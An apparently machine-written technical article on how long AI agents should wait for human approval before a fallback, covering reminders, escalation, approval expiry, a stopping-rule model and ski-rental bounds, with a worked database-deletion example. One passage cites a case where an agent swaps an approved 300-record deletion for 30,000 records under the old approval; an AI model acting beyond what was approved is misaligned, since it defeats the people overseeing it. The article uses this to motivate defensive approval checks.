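# Choosing timeout lengths for AI agent requests awaiting human approval

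## What an approval timeout is

An approval timeout is the longest time an AI agent waits for a person to approve or reject a step before it does something else. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by itself, such as reading files, running commands or changing records. Most agents need a person's approval for some steps, so they send a request and pause before taking them. Without a timeout, an agent could wait indefinitely if the person never replied.

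Suppose an agent maintains a company's database. At 16:00 on a weekday, it asks the database engineer for permission to delete 300 records from production, the live database for customers' orders, because they look like leftover test data. Nobody answers. *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a worked example from Temporal, which makes software for long multi-step jobs, uses almost the same request, "Delete all test data from the production database". That agent pauses if it rates the action as risky, and cancels the action if nobody decides within five minutes. Five minutes is the sample's default, presumably short so that a developer can watch it run out.

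The message at 16:00 is an approval request, which asks a person to permit, refuse or decide something. The fallback is what the agent does if nobody answers before the timeout. The agent could run the deletion anyway, refuse it, ask someone else, or bring the whole job to a safe stop. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enforcing company rules on agents, gives a request three outcomes (approved, rejected, timed out) and lets the company choose whether a timeout means "Terminate or Hold". If holding means that the request stays open, the timeout doesn't end the agent's wait.

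People take very different lengths of time to answer, so an average is not much use for setting the timeout. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 earlier requests from a period when its agents had no timeout (the numbers are invented). The engineers answered 600 within ten minutes, 850 within two hours and 940 eventually. They never answered the other 60. The response-time distribution shows the share of all requests answered within each length of time, which here is 60% within ten minutes, 85% within two hours and never more than 94%. Leaving out the 60 unanswered requests would make the distribution reach 100%, as if every request would be answered if the agent waited long enough. Only a decision counts as an answer here. An engineer who replies "looking" has only acknowledged the request, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency and time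 to acknowledgement as separate measures.

By 18:00, two hours have passed without an answer, and the response rate takes that silence into account. The response rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per minute that an answer arrives now, given that none has arrived yet. Suppose that of the 400 requests still open after ten minutes, the engineers answered 20 in the eleventh minute, a rate of 5% a minute. Of the 150 still open after two hours, suppose they answered 3 in the next ten minutes, or about 0.2% a minute. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, and makes the simpler assumption that the person is available with the same probability *a* in every period, whatever happened before. A lone question then waits 1/*a* periods on average, and a long silence doesn't make an answer in the next period any less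 likely. The model has no timeout, so a question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the information elsewhere and withdraws the question.

While the request waits, the test records distort tonight's sales report, and the agent cannot rebuild the reporting tables until somebody decides on the deletion. The wait cost is the total of such losses up to a given time. Wang and colleagues apply a fixed penalty, the "delay weight", for each period in which a task stays unfinished, and separate penalties for interrupting the person and for the time the person spends answering. Only the delay penalty keeps growing while the request is pending. An agent with other work to do can limit this penalty. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to company software, the agent immediately gets an identifier for the pending approval and carries on with other tasks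 until the decision comes.

The possible benefit of waiting is the answer value, which is how much better the outcome is likely to be if the engineer decides than if the fallback runs. For example, she may know that 40 of the 300 records belong to a real customer who started out as a tester. If she would choose what the fallback does anyway, the answer value is zero, however long the agent waits. Roughly, waiting another minute makes sense while the response rate times the answer value exceeds the loss from that minute of delay.

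### Four timers that are not the timeout

A reminder sends the request to the same person again, but the agent keeps waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses one time limit for both reminders and timeouts, saying that if the user has not responded within T minutes, the agent should notify again, proceed with a safe default or abort. Only the last two end the wait, so the reminder and the timeout need separate values. The sample program in El Bruno's *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (2026) gives the user five seconds to answer, asks up to five times, and then denies the action. If the user never answers, the reminder interval is five seconds and the timeout is 25 seconds.

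An escalation step is the time one person has to answer before the request passes to the next. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for organising large groups of agents, a question that isn't answered in time stays open and goes to the superior of the agent responsible, along with the original request. The missing reply does not count as acceptance. The terms overlap, because asking someone else can also be the fallback after a timeout. When an engineer's step ends, she has timed out, but the request has not, because her deputy can still answer it.

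An approval's expiry limits how long the approval stays valid after someone grants it. This limit is needed because the facts can change between the decision and the action. In *Day 20｜什麼時候 Agent 必須停下來問人？* (roughly, "When must an agent stop and ask a person?"), r00t4dog (2026) describes an agent that asks to delete 300 customer records, after which the model swaps in a set of 30,000 and the old approval still counts. r00t4dog proposes storing each approval with a fingerprint of the exact action, an issue time and an expiry time, and asking again if the fingerprint does not match or the time has passed. The request itself may also be hours old when someone approves it, so *Right to History* (2026) sends an approved action back through all the original checks, in case permissions changed during the hold. Similarly, in *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval updates the system's state, and the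 system then checks the action against its rules again.

The platform's limit on keeping a paused run comes from the underlying software and is separate from the approval timeout. Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, a tutorial for Microsoft's agent service, covers unanswered pauses and the platform's retention limits under separate headings. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that one of its services ends a session after 15 minutes of unanswered health checks, which can happen if the code that waits for the reviewer also blocks those checks. A two-hour approval timeout inside such a session would never fire, because the run and its fallback would be lost after 15 minutes. Temporal's software, by contrast, can hold a paused run indefinitely without using computing power.

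The database request uses all five timers: a reminder after 20 minutes, an escalation step of 45 minutes, a timeout of two hours, a 30-minute limit on how long an approval stays valid, and a one-day limit on how long the platform keeps paused runs.

| Clock | If nobody answers | If the deputy approves at 17:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The agent asks the engineer and pauses; every timer except the approval's expiry starts | Same |
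| 16:20 | Reminder to the engineer | Same |
| 16:45 | The escalation step ends and the request passes to her deputy | Same |
| 17:50 | The agent is still waiting | The timeout stops; the approval's 30 minutes start |
| 18:00 | The timeout passes; the agent drops the deletion and records that nobody answered | No effect; the agent is waiting for a nightly backup to finish before it deletes |
| 18:20 | No effect | The approval expires; if the backup is still running, the agent must ask again |
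| 16:00 next day | The platform would discard the run if it were still paused | Same |

The order of these time limits matters. If the escalation step ended at 17:55, the deputy would have only five minutes to answer. If the platform kept runs for only an hour, neither the timeout nor the deputy would have any effect after 17:00. When the engineer reads her messages at 18:10 and presses "approve", there should be nothing left to approve. Temporal's sample handles this by accepting a decision only if it carries the identifier of the request now pending.

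### Too short and too long

If an approval timeout is too short, the agent stops waiting before the answer arrives. For example, it might give up at 16:10, five minutes before the engineer leaves a meeting ready to say yes. Too long a timeout stalls work when nobody is available to answer. If the engineer left for the airport at 15:50 with her phone off and her deputy is ill, the agent might wait until 18:00 to do what it could have done at 16:01.

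In the invented records, a ten-minute timeout would fire on 400 of the 1,000 requests, 340 of which would have been answered later. A two-hour timeout would fire on only 150, 90 of which would have been answered later. The longer limit therefore gets 250 more requests answered, but the 150 that still time out wait a total of 300 hours, compared with about 67 hours for the 400 that time out under the ten-minute limit. When a timeout fires, the agent can't tell whether it gave up too early or waited for nothing, because it hears nothing from either an engineer about to reply or one on a plane.

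People who build agents disagree about whether approval requests should have a time limit. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) writes that a timeout followed by denial prevents a stall but "answers for the person". Joshi's own rule is that a running harness, the program around a language model that turns its replies into actions, never answers a request automatically. Of five other harnesses whose behaviour Joshi noted, four wait without a limit, though this rests on Joshi's memory of manual tests, with no versions or dates recorded. AWS lists approval workflows with no timeout or escalation path among common mistakes, because the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable.

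Some of this disagreement probably comes from the different settings. Joshi built a desktop program, whose user is often sitting in front of it and can see that it has stopped. AWS is writing for companies whose reviewers may be in another department. For work that starts with nobody watching, such as a scheduled overnight job, Joshi instead wants the harness to refuse immediately anything that would need approval, which amounts to a timeout of zero.

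### Why the fallback affects the length

Suppose the engineer approves 90% of such deletions and is always right. A good deletion is worth $100 to the company, and a bad one does $20,000 of damage. If the fallback is to refuse, her answer matters only in the 90% of cases she would approve, so the answer value is 0.9 × $100 = $90. If the fallback is to proceed, her answer matters only in the 10% she would reject, so the answer value is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000. The company can therefore justify over twenty times as much in waiting costs when the fallback is to proceed as when it is to refuse.

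A limit that ends in refusal can therefore often be fairly short, particularly if the agent can ask again tomorrow. Refusal delays the work and sometimes means a missed opportunity. A limit that ends in action has to give someone enough time to see the request first, and if the possible damage is bad enough, no practical limit is long enough. Most of the designs above avoid this problem by refusing. *Right to History* treats a timeout as a rejection, AWS describes the safe fallback as "typically blocking the operation", and El Bruno's rule is "Silence is not consent." But refusal would be the more harmful fallback if the 300 records were filling the last of the disk and the orders system would fail at 17:00.

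The distinction between refusing and acting when a human doesn't respond long predates AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale of automation while writing about remotely operated underwater vehicles. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reproduce the scale in *Human control of AI systems*. At level 5, the computer selects an action and "implements it if human approves", so nothing happens if the human doesn't respond. At level 6, the computer selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it", so the action goes ahead without a response, which makes this level an approval timeout with "proceed" as its fallback.

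The better-known wording of level 6, from the version of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in 2000, gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Shneiderman (2020) reprints that version in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* but calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it puts everything on one dimension. A restricted time is rather different from plenty of time, and neither version gives a number.

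*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that treats the two positions as different kinds of role. A person is "constitutive" if the process produces nothing without them, and "corrective" if it runs by default and they can step in to change or override the result. Missing the timeout holds up the work if the approver is constitutive, but a corrective approver loses the chance to prevent the action. A corrective engineer who reads the message at 18:05 can only try to restore the 300 records from a backup.

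## When further waiting stops being worth it

As a rough rule, another minute of waiting should do more good than harm. An exact version of this rule follows from a model by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Their software assistants rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California, and a fixed five-minute limit on waiting for users had led to some bad decisions.

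Scerri and colleagues write each plan for getting a decision as a string of letters. In H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. H alone means the agent waits indefinitely, and A alone means it never asks. The plan for the database request, which gives the engineer 45 minutes and her deputy the remaining 75, would be H₁(45)H₂(75)A. The A can stand for any fallback the agent can carry out by itself, including refusing the deletion.

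The value of a plan depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is at each moment, how much is lost by waiting, and what the agent can do to gain more time. The quality of a decision is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes, so even a small chance of a $20,000 mistake lowers it a lot. The agent can gain time, written D, by postponing a meeting until a user has replied, for example. H(5)A has no D, so only the first three inputs matter.

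Suppose the timeout is *T* minutes. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of requests answered per minute at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) the share still unanswered at the timeout. *Q* is the value of the person's decision, *R* is the value of the fallback, and *W*(*t*) is the wait cost up to time *t*. In this notation, the paper's equation 5, for the expected utility of asking and then taking control back, is:

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*R*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

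The integral covers the requests that someone answers in time. Each contributes the value of the person's decision minus the loss from waiting for it. The rest of the equation covers the requests that time out, which contribute the value of the fallback minus the loss from the whole wait. A timed-out request is therefore worse than never asking, because the agent uses the same fallback after a delay.

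Scerri and colleagues mention in a footnote that differentiating the expected utility gives the best time to take control back. The result is simple if *Q* and *R* stay constant during the wait. Imagine making the timeout one minute longer. Requests that already have answers are unaffected. A share *p*(*T*) gets answered in the extra minute, and each of these gains *Q* − *R*, which is the answer value *V*. But every request still open at *T* has to pay for the extra minute, at the current rise in wait cost, *W*′(*T*). The net change is:

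dEU/d*T* = *p*(*T*) × *V* − *S*(*T*) × *W*′(*T*) = *S*(*T*) × [*r*(*T*) × *V* − *W*′(*T*)]

Here *r*(*T*) is the response rate, *p*(*T*) divided by *S*(*T*). Since *S*(*T*) can't be negative, only the bracket decides whether a longer timeout helps, and the agent should keep waiting while:

*r*(*T*) × *V* > *W*′(*T*)

The left side is the expected gain from waiting one more minute, and the right side is the cost, both in dollars per minute. The rule leaves out the cost of waiting so far because the agent can't recover it by stopping now. An hour without a reply matters only if it changes the chance of an answer in the next minute.

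Mandelbaum and Shimkin had already derived the same condition for telephone callers on hold in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues* (2000). A caller who can't see the queue should hang up when the response rate falls to the cost of a minute's wait divided by the value of being served. Because the condition uses the ratio of cost to value, multiplying both by ten doesn't change how long the caller should wait.

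### Four patterns of reply

Suppose an answer is worth $300 more than the fallback, delay costs $2 a minute, and the median reply takes 10 minutes. The agent should wait while the chance of an answer in the next minute is above $2/$300, which is about 0.67%, or 1 in 150. It is hard to tell from the median when the chance will fall below that level, and the following patterns of reply give very different timeouts.

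With a constant response rate, a median of 10 minutes means a rate of 0.069 a minute (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 10). The next minute of waiting is then worth about $21 and costs $2. This is still true after an hour of silence, because the silence doesn't change the chance of an answer in the next minute, so the agent should never stop waiting. An answer takes 14.4 minutes on average and costs $29 in delay, so asking gains $271 over using the fallback at once. If delay cost $25 a minute, each minute of waiting would cost about $4 more than it was worth, and the agent shouldn't wait at all. No steady delay cost would make a timeout of, say, half an hour uniquely best.

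Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that a rising response rate also leads to an all-or-nothing choice, but making it requires comparing the whole wait with no wait. If the first few minutes aren't worth waiting through but later ones would be, stopping in between means sitting through the early minutes without reaching the worthwhile ones. They doubt that callers see their situation this way, since callers would have to become more hopeful the longer they were on hold.

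A falling rate gives a definite timeout. Suppose the rate after *t* minutes is 1/(*t* + 10) per minute, which is 10% at the start, 5% after ten minutes and 1% after an hour and a half. The median wait is again 10 minutes. The rate falls to 1 in 150 after 140 minutes, so the agent should stop waiting then. By that time, 93% of requests have been answered.

The rate can fall like this even if no individual approver gets slower. Sherzer and Kerner (2017), in *Customers' abandonment strategy in an M/G/1 queue*, give the example of a ticket machine that both locals and visitors use. A local needs only a few seconds, so someone still at the machine after that is probably a visitor who will take a good while longer. Similarly, an approval request that is still open after an hour has probably reached one of the slower approvers, or a usually fast one who is slow that day.

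A wide range of timeouts does almost as well as the best one, 140 minutes. With this falling rate, the best timeout gains $226 on average over using the fallback immediately, while stopping at 90 minutes or at four hours gains about $224. A team that is unsure between two and three hours can therefore pick either. Even a one-hour timeout gains $218, but a ten-minute timeout gains only $136 because half the answers arrive too late.

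Some requests never reach anyone. Suppose that 20% of them go unseen, and that the people who see the other 80% reply at a constant rate with a median of 10 minutes. The chance that a still-open request is one of the unseen ones grows with every minute of silence, and the overall response rate falls:

*r*(*t*) = 0.8 × 0.069 × *e*^(−0.069*t*) / (0.2 + 0.8 × *e*^(−0.069*t*))

This drops to 1 in 150 after about 52 minutes. By then 78% of all requests have been answered, and nobody will ever see roughly nine in ten of those still open. The agent should therefore give up after less than an hour. The people who see its requests reply exactly as quickly as those for whom it should have waited indefinitely, so the share of unseen requests matters more here than reply speed.

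Mandelbaum and Shimkin use the same idea to explain why callers hang up after a while. In their model, some callers land in a "fault" position where nobody will ever serve them, and they aren't told. They note that this happened to real telephone subscribers in the Stockholm area, whose data Palm used in a classic study of impatience. Subscribers who misdialled often got no ringing tone, however long they held the line.

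The rate can also drop and later recover. Suppose the engineer answers at a rate of 0.069 for the first 20 minutes, answers nothing during a meeting, and then resumes the old rate. The rule accounts only for the next minute, so an agent following it stops waiting at minute 20. But if the agent waits through the meeting, it can expect to gain $271 once she is back, the same as for a new request. Waiting through the meeting costs $2 a minute, so it is worthwhile if the meeting lasts less than about 136 minutes.

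If the meeting lasts 100 minutes, for example, waiting through it gains $271 − $200 = $71 for each request still open, so the agent should wait. If it lasts 200 minutes, waiting would lose $129, so the agent should stop at minute 20. Stopping at minute 20 and waiting indefinitely are both local optima, meaning that a slightly different timeout would be no better, so the agent has to compare their totals. If her rate dropped again later, the agent would also have to consider stopping at that drop. It should always consider using the fallback immediately too, in case the first stretch of waiting isn't worth its cost.

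The comparison also depends on when the agent makes it. If an agent has already waited until only 90 minutes of the long meeting are left, it should keep waiting, since the remaining delay costs $180 and the expected gain afterwards is $271. Stopping at minute 20 would have been better, but the money lost to waiting since then can't be recovered.

### Whether to set a timeout at all

Lemma 1 in Scerri and colleagues' paper gives the condition under which the agent should ever take the decision back. It should do so if, at some moment, the expected cost of leaving the decision with the person indefinitely is more than the answer value. If τ is the time at which the answer arrives, there must be some *t* for which:

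E[*W*(τ) − *W*(*t*) | no answer by *t*] > *V*

If the response rate is constant and the wait cost doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. In the example with a constant rate and a delay cost of $2 a minute, the expected remaining cost is $29 at the start, after an hour and after a day. It never gets near $300. Even a large total cost doesn't justify a timeout in such a case, because only the cost still to come matters at each moment.

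The lemma compares stopping with waiting forever, so it can show that a timeout is needed but not how long it should be. With the falling rate of 1/(*t* + 10), the expected remaining wait is infinite from the first minute, because a few replies take enormously long. The agent should still ask, with a timeout of 140 minutes. Waits with this falling rate follow a form of the Pareto distribution, and Sherzer and Kerner point out that someone facing a Pareto-distributed wait is certain to give up eventually, however valuable the service.

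If the cost of delay accelerates, a timeout can be worthwhile even when the response rate never changes. Suppose delay costs $2 a minute at first, and this doubles every half hour. At a constant response rate of 0.069, waiting is worth about $21 a minute throughout, and the cost of delay reaches that level after 101 minutes. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* has the same result for callers. If their waiting costs grow faster than in proportion to time, it is rational for them to hang up after a finite wait, even if there is no chance that their call has been forgotten.

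Scerri and colleagues calculated scores on an arbitrary scale, using exponentially rising penalties. For a small meeting whose user was in the office, deciding immediately scored 14.8, asking and later taking the decision back scored 41.9, and asking with no timeout scored −277. For a large meeting whose user was away from the department, asking with a timeout scored 14.6, the same as not asking, because the user was so unlikely to reply in time. Waiting indefinitely scored about −2 × 10¹⁷ in that case. The size of that number is largely due to the exponential function, but the order of the options is plausible.

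They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, each with its own constant response rate and decision quality. When the harm from waiting grew slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When it grew fast, the best plan was usually to give that decision-maker a short time and then take control back. Longer plans, with several people or steps to buy time, did best when the harm grew at a moderate rate.

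A step that gives the user more time to answer changes the right timeout because it makes waiting less harmful. If the agent can postpone tonight's sales report by an hour, the disputed test records do no harm in that hour, so it makes sense to wait longer for the engineer. Scerri and colleagues state in Lemma 2 that such a step is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm the step itself causes. In their example, it helped most at intermediate response rates, because extra time makes little difference when a user hardly ever answers or already answers quickly.

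### A limit for an unknown distribution

A company that has just started using agents may have no idea how quickly its approvers reply. It can still set a reasonable limit on waiting by using the ski-rental problem, a standard puzzle in computer science. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent skis by the day or buy them for a fixed price. The usual solution is to rent until the total rent equals the price of the skis, then buy.

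Each minute the agent waits is like another day's rent. Taking the fallback is like buying, because it ends the running cost in return for a single loss. That loss is the answer value, the $300 by which the person's answer would have been better than the fallback. The agent should therefore wait until the accumulated delay cost equals the answer value, which takes 150 minutes at $2 a minute.

An agent following the rule loses at most twice as much as an ideal agent that knows in advance when the answer will come. Losses include the delay and, if the agent uses the fallback, the $300. When the answer would arrive within 150 minutes, both agents wait for it and lose the same amount. When it would take longer or never come, the ideal agent uses the fallback immediately and loses $300, while the agent following the rule loses $300 in delay and another $300 through the fallback.

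No other fixed limit has a better guarantee. With a 60-minute limit, the worst case is an answer that would have come just afterwards. The delay costs $120 and the fallback costs $300, which together is 3.5 times the roughly $120 it would have cost to wait another moment. With a five-hour limit, the worst case is an answer that never comes, and the total is $900 instead of the $300 it would have cost to use the fallback immediately.

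Karlin, Manasse and colleagues (1990), in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, applied the rule to a program that is waiting for another program to release a shared resource. The program can keep checking, which uses processor time, or step aside, which uses a fixed amount of processor time because the computer must later restore the program's state. Under the rule, it keeps checking until it has used that same amount of time, then steps aside. They prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2. For the closely related problem of when a processor should discard its copy of shared data, they credit the factor of 2 to their 1988 work with Rudolph and Sleator.

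The table shows how the rule performs on the four reply patterns. Gains are averages per request, compared with using the fallback immediately, and the answer value is $300 in every case.

| Pattern of reply | Best timeout | Gain at the best timeout | Gain under the ski-rental rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, delay at $2 a minute | None; wait indefinitely | $271 | $271 (150 minutes) |
| Constant rate, delay at $25 a minute | Zero; do not wait | $0 | −$34 (12 minutes) |
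| Falling rate, $2 a minute | 140 minutes | $226 | $226 (150 minutes) |
| 20% never seen, $2 a minute | 52 minutes | $190 | $157 (150 minutes) |
| 100-minute meeting, $2 a minute | None; wait indefinitely | $221 | $213 (150 minutes) |
| 200-minute meeting, $2 a minute | 20 minutes | $203 | $138 (150 minutes) |

The result for the falling rate is near-perfect partly because the stopping rule and the ski-rental rule are almost the same when the response rate is roughly one divided by the time waited so far. The largest loss in the table comes from the long meeting, where the agent spends 130 minutes waiting for someone who can't reply. Knowing her calendar would be worth $65 a request, much more than the gain from choosing the better of 140 and 150 minutes.

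Karlin and colleagues also found that choosing the limit at random improves the guarantee. The agent draws a new limit for each request, between zero and 150 minutes, with longer limits more likely than shorter ones. With *C* = 150 minutes, the probability density at limit *t* is *e*^(*t*/*C*) / (*C*(*e* − 1)), and the median limit is about 93 minutes. For any response time, the agent's average cost is at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, times that of the ideal agent. This guarantee requires that the response time not depend on the draw, so it would fail if an approver knew the limit for each request and always replied a minute too late.

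The 1.58 is an average over the draws, and individual requests can cost more than they would under the fixed rule. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) puts the chance of paying more than twice the best cost at up to (√*e* − 1)/(*e* − 1), or about 38%. Suppose the engineer would answer after 75 minutes, when the delay would have cost $150. In 38% of draws the limit is shorter than that, and the agent loses over $300 by giving up, though it would have got her answer under the fixed limit of 150 minutes. A randomised timeout is also awkward for the approvers, who can't learn how long they have. For most companies the improved average probably isn't worth it.

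Knowing even a little about response times helps more than randomizing the time limit. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives a formula for setting a random limit when only the average response time is known. It applies when that average is below about 84% of the break-even time. If the average answer takes 14.4 minutes and the break-even time is 150 minutes, the formula lowers the guaranteed factor from 1.58 to about 1.07. But a single request that never gets an answer makes the true average infinite, so the formula only helps a company whose approvers always reply eventually.

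Karlin and colleagues show that if the distribution of response times is stable, the best fixed limit for that distribution also has an average cost at most 1.58 times the ideal agent's. The random rule stays within 1.58 times the ideal agent's cost for every possible response time, and therefore for any mixture of them. Since the random rule's cost is an average over fixed limits, at least one of those limits must do at least as well. A company can thus get the better guarantee without drawing limits at random, provided that it knows the distribution of its approvers' response times and that distribution doesn't change.

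### Wrong costs, busy approvers and answers that change with time

Both rules require the answer value and the delay cost, which in practice someone has to guess. How far a wrong guess moves the timeout depends on the pattern of reply. With the falling rate, guessing that an answer is worth $600 when it is worth $300 moves the timeout from 140 to 290 minutes, and guessing $150 moves it to 65. The first error costs only about $4 per request and the second about $6, because the gain changes slowly around the best timeout. When 20% of requests go unseen, the same wrong guesses move the timeout from 52 minutes to 63 or 41.

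With a constant rate, a wrong guess usually doesn't change the agent's decision, but occasionally it reverses it. When waiting costs $2 a minute, the agent should wait indefinitely if the answer is worth more than $29 and not wait at all if it is worth less. Scerri and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the expected response time in their system. The number of situations in which the assistant would ask its user hardly changed over most of the range but shifted sharply within a narrow part of it.

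The ski-rental guarantee weakens in proportion to the company's error in estimating the answer value. If the true value is half or twice the estimate, the worst case rises from two to three times the best achievable cost. This is tolerable when the company can estimate the value to within a factor of two, but not when the value depends mostly on an unlikely disaster whose probability nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

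The model also treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that handing a user many decisions at once lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. A standard queue formula in *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives the size of this effect. Suppose one approver needs five minutes per request on average and requests arrive at random. At six requests an hour, a request waits an average of 5 minutes before the approver starts on it. At 10.8 an hour, when the approver is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 45 minutes, and at 11.4 an hour it is 95 minutes.

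In such a queue, the rate at which the approver gets to a waiting request stays the same however long the request has waited, but it depends on the load. At 11.4 requests an hour, the rate is 0.01 a minute, so if an answer is worth $300, each minute of waiting is worth $3. Above 11.6 requests an hour, that value drops below the $2 a minute that waiting costs, and the request should stop waiting. Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that in a plain queue of this kind, customers whose waiting cost is high relative to the value of service should leave immediately unless someone is free, and everyone else should stay until served. For agents, this would mean sending requests with expensive delays and low answer values straight to the fallback when the approver is busy, rather than shortening every timeout a little.

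Wang and colleagues calculate the penalty when requests delay each other. If two tasks can't continue without the same person, sharing that person adds a penalty equal to the lower of the two tasks' delay penalties per period times the average wait for the person to become available. If the delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the average wait is 2 periods and the added penalty is 1 × 2 = 2. They also prove that no method that ranks tasks by scoring each one alone can always put the right question first. In their example, the urgent task should come first when there are two tasks, but adding a third makes it better to answer the less urgent one first, because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer in the records. Their results suggest that a timeout calculated from one request's own numbers will be somewhat too long when other requests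 are waiting behind it.

Adding a second approver makes waiting more worthwhile. If the agent asks two people at once and each replies independently at a constant rate of 0.069 per minute, the combined rate is 0.139. Waiting is then worth about $42 a minute, which exceeds the $25 a minute delay cost that ruled out waiting for one person. Scerri and colleagues leave out such parallel requests, and interrupting two people has its own drawbacks.

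More often the agent asks one person first and then the other. Because the second person could still answer, the first should get less time than if she were the only one asked. With the falling rate, asking a single person gains $226 on average. If the engineer's deputy replies in the same pattern and would decide just as well, the engineer's answer is worth only $300 − $226 = $74 more than passing the request on. The rate of 1/(*t* + 10) times $74 falls to $2 after 27 minutes, so an engineer who would get 140 minutes on her own should get only 27 if a deputy is ready to take over.

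The last assumption is that neither the person's decision nor the fallback gets better or worse during the wait. Scerri and colleagues consider this reasonable for decisions about fixed facts or preferences, but less so when the situation keeps changing. If the qualities do change, differentiating equation 5 gives an extra term, and the agent should keep waiting while:

*r*(*T*) × *V*(*T*) + *R*′(*T*) > *W*′(*T*)

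Here *V*(*T*) is the value of an answer at time *T*, and *R*′(*T*) is how fast the fallback is improving then. Suppose the fallback stays the same, but the engineer's advantage over it halves every hour because the description of the database she is relying on becomes increasingly outdated. With the constant response rate and a delay cost of $2 a minute, the agent should now stop after about 203 minutes instead of waiting indefinitely.

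The fallback can improve if the agent keeps working on the question while it waits. For example, the agent may be able to compare the 300 records with old invoices and find the ones that belong to a real customer. If this work adds $3 a minute to the value of the agent's own decision, the agent should delay the fallback even when there is no chance of a reply. The engineer's answer becomes less valuable as the agent learns what she knows. Once the agent has checked all the invoices, the ordinary rule applies again, with a lower value for her answer and a shorter remaining wait.

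## What waiting costs, and what makes a request urgent

The stopping rule requires a figure for the cost of waiting another minute, which the examples so far assumed to be $2. To work out a real figure, a company has to identify what is held up while the agent waits. For the database request, most of the cost comes from people's time and very little from the agent itself.

Suppose two analysts can't finish the sales figures until the agent rebuilds the reporting tables, and each analyst's time costs the company $60 an hour. If they have nothing else to do, the delay costs $120 an hour.

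The agent may also be holding something others need, such as a database lock, which stops other programs from changing the locked records. If the agent locks the 300 records before asking, an order from the real customer among them will hang until the engineer replies. It's better to ask first and take the lock after the approval, although the records can then change during the wait.

Waiting for approval can tie up machines. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured what agents reserve on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running them. AgentCore doesn't charge for processor time during a wait, but it keeps a separate virtual machine for every conversation and counts each one against the customer's quota. The customer-service conversations in the test lasted 33 seconds on average. Unless the client closed a conversation, its machine stayed reserved for another 15 minutes, so the same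 traffic took up 28 times as many machines. The paper studied waits for the model, which had a median of 2.7 seconds, but a wait for a person reserves a machine in the same way if the session stays open. A two-hour wait for approval would hold a machine that could have served about 218 of the test's conversations one after another. This does little harm until the quota is full, but then it becomes a serious problem.

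The last item is the model's context. At each step the model processes the whole conversation so far, and providers keep a processed copy, the prompt cache, to make this cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the copy lasts five minutes after its last use, or an hour at a higher price. For Claude Fable 5.2, a million tokens (pieces of words) cost $0.20 to read from the cache, $10 to write to the five-minute cache and $16 to write to the one-hour cache. With the five-minute cache, a context of 200,000 tokens therefore costs $0.04 to read back if the engineer answers in time and $2.00 to rebuild if she doesn't. Waiting longer doesn't increase the $1.96 difference.

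The one-hour cache costs $1.20 more to write for this agent, so a single pause of between five minutes and an hour justifies it. Many agents don't use it by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the company's coding agent caches the main conversation for an hour for subscribers within their plan's included usage, but for five minutes for customers who pay through an API key. Subagents, which the main agent starts as helpers, get five minutes in both cases.

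An agent can also keep the cache alive by sending a small request every few minutes, as *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Refreshing every four minutes costs about $0.60 an hour. After a little over three hours, the refreshes have cost as much as rebuilding the cache, so by the ski-rental rule the agent should then let it lapse.

The table adds up the costs of the database request. The wages and the machine price are assumptions.

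| Item | Assumption | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' time | Two people at $60 an hour with nothing else to do | $120.00 |
| Reserved machine | The session stays open | $0.40 |
| Model context | One cache refresh every four minutes | $0.60 |
| Database lock | The agent takes no lock before approval | $0.00 |
| Total | | $121.00 |

This is just over $2 a minute, and 99% of it is the analysts' time. If they have other work and lose only a quarter of their time, the total drops to $31 an hour. With the falling reply rate from the previous section and an answer worth $300, the best timeout rises from about 140 minutes to nine and a half hours. If nobody is waiting for the tables, the cost is $1 an hour and the formula gives 12 days, though the assumed reply pattern means very little over that long a wait. A company should therefore find out who is waiting, and how much of their time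 is being lost, before it considers token prices.

The facts in a request can also become outdated during the wait. The request describes the database as it was at 16:00. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that any of the 300 records changes, which would require the agent to ask again. An approval that arrives after two hours is then usable 81% of the time, so an answer worth $300 at the start is worth $243. This loss belongs in the answer value, and adding it to the wait cost as well would count it twice.

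### How long agents wait for people

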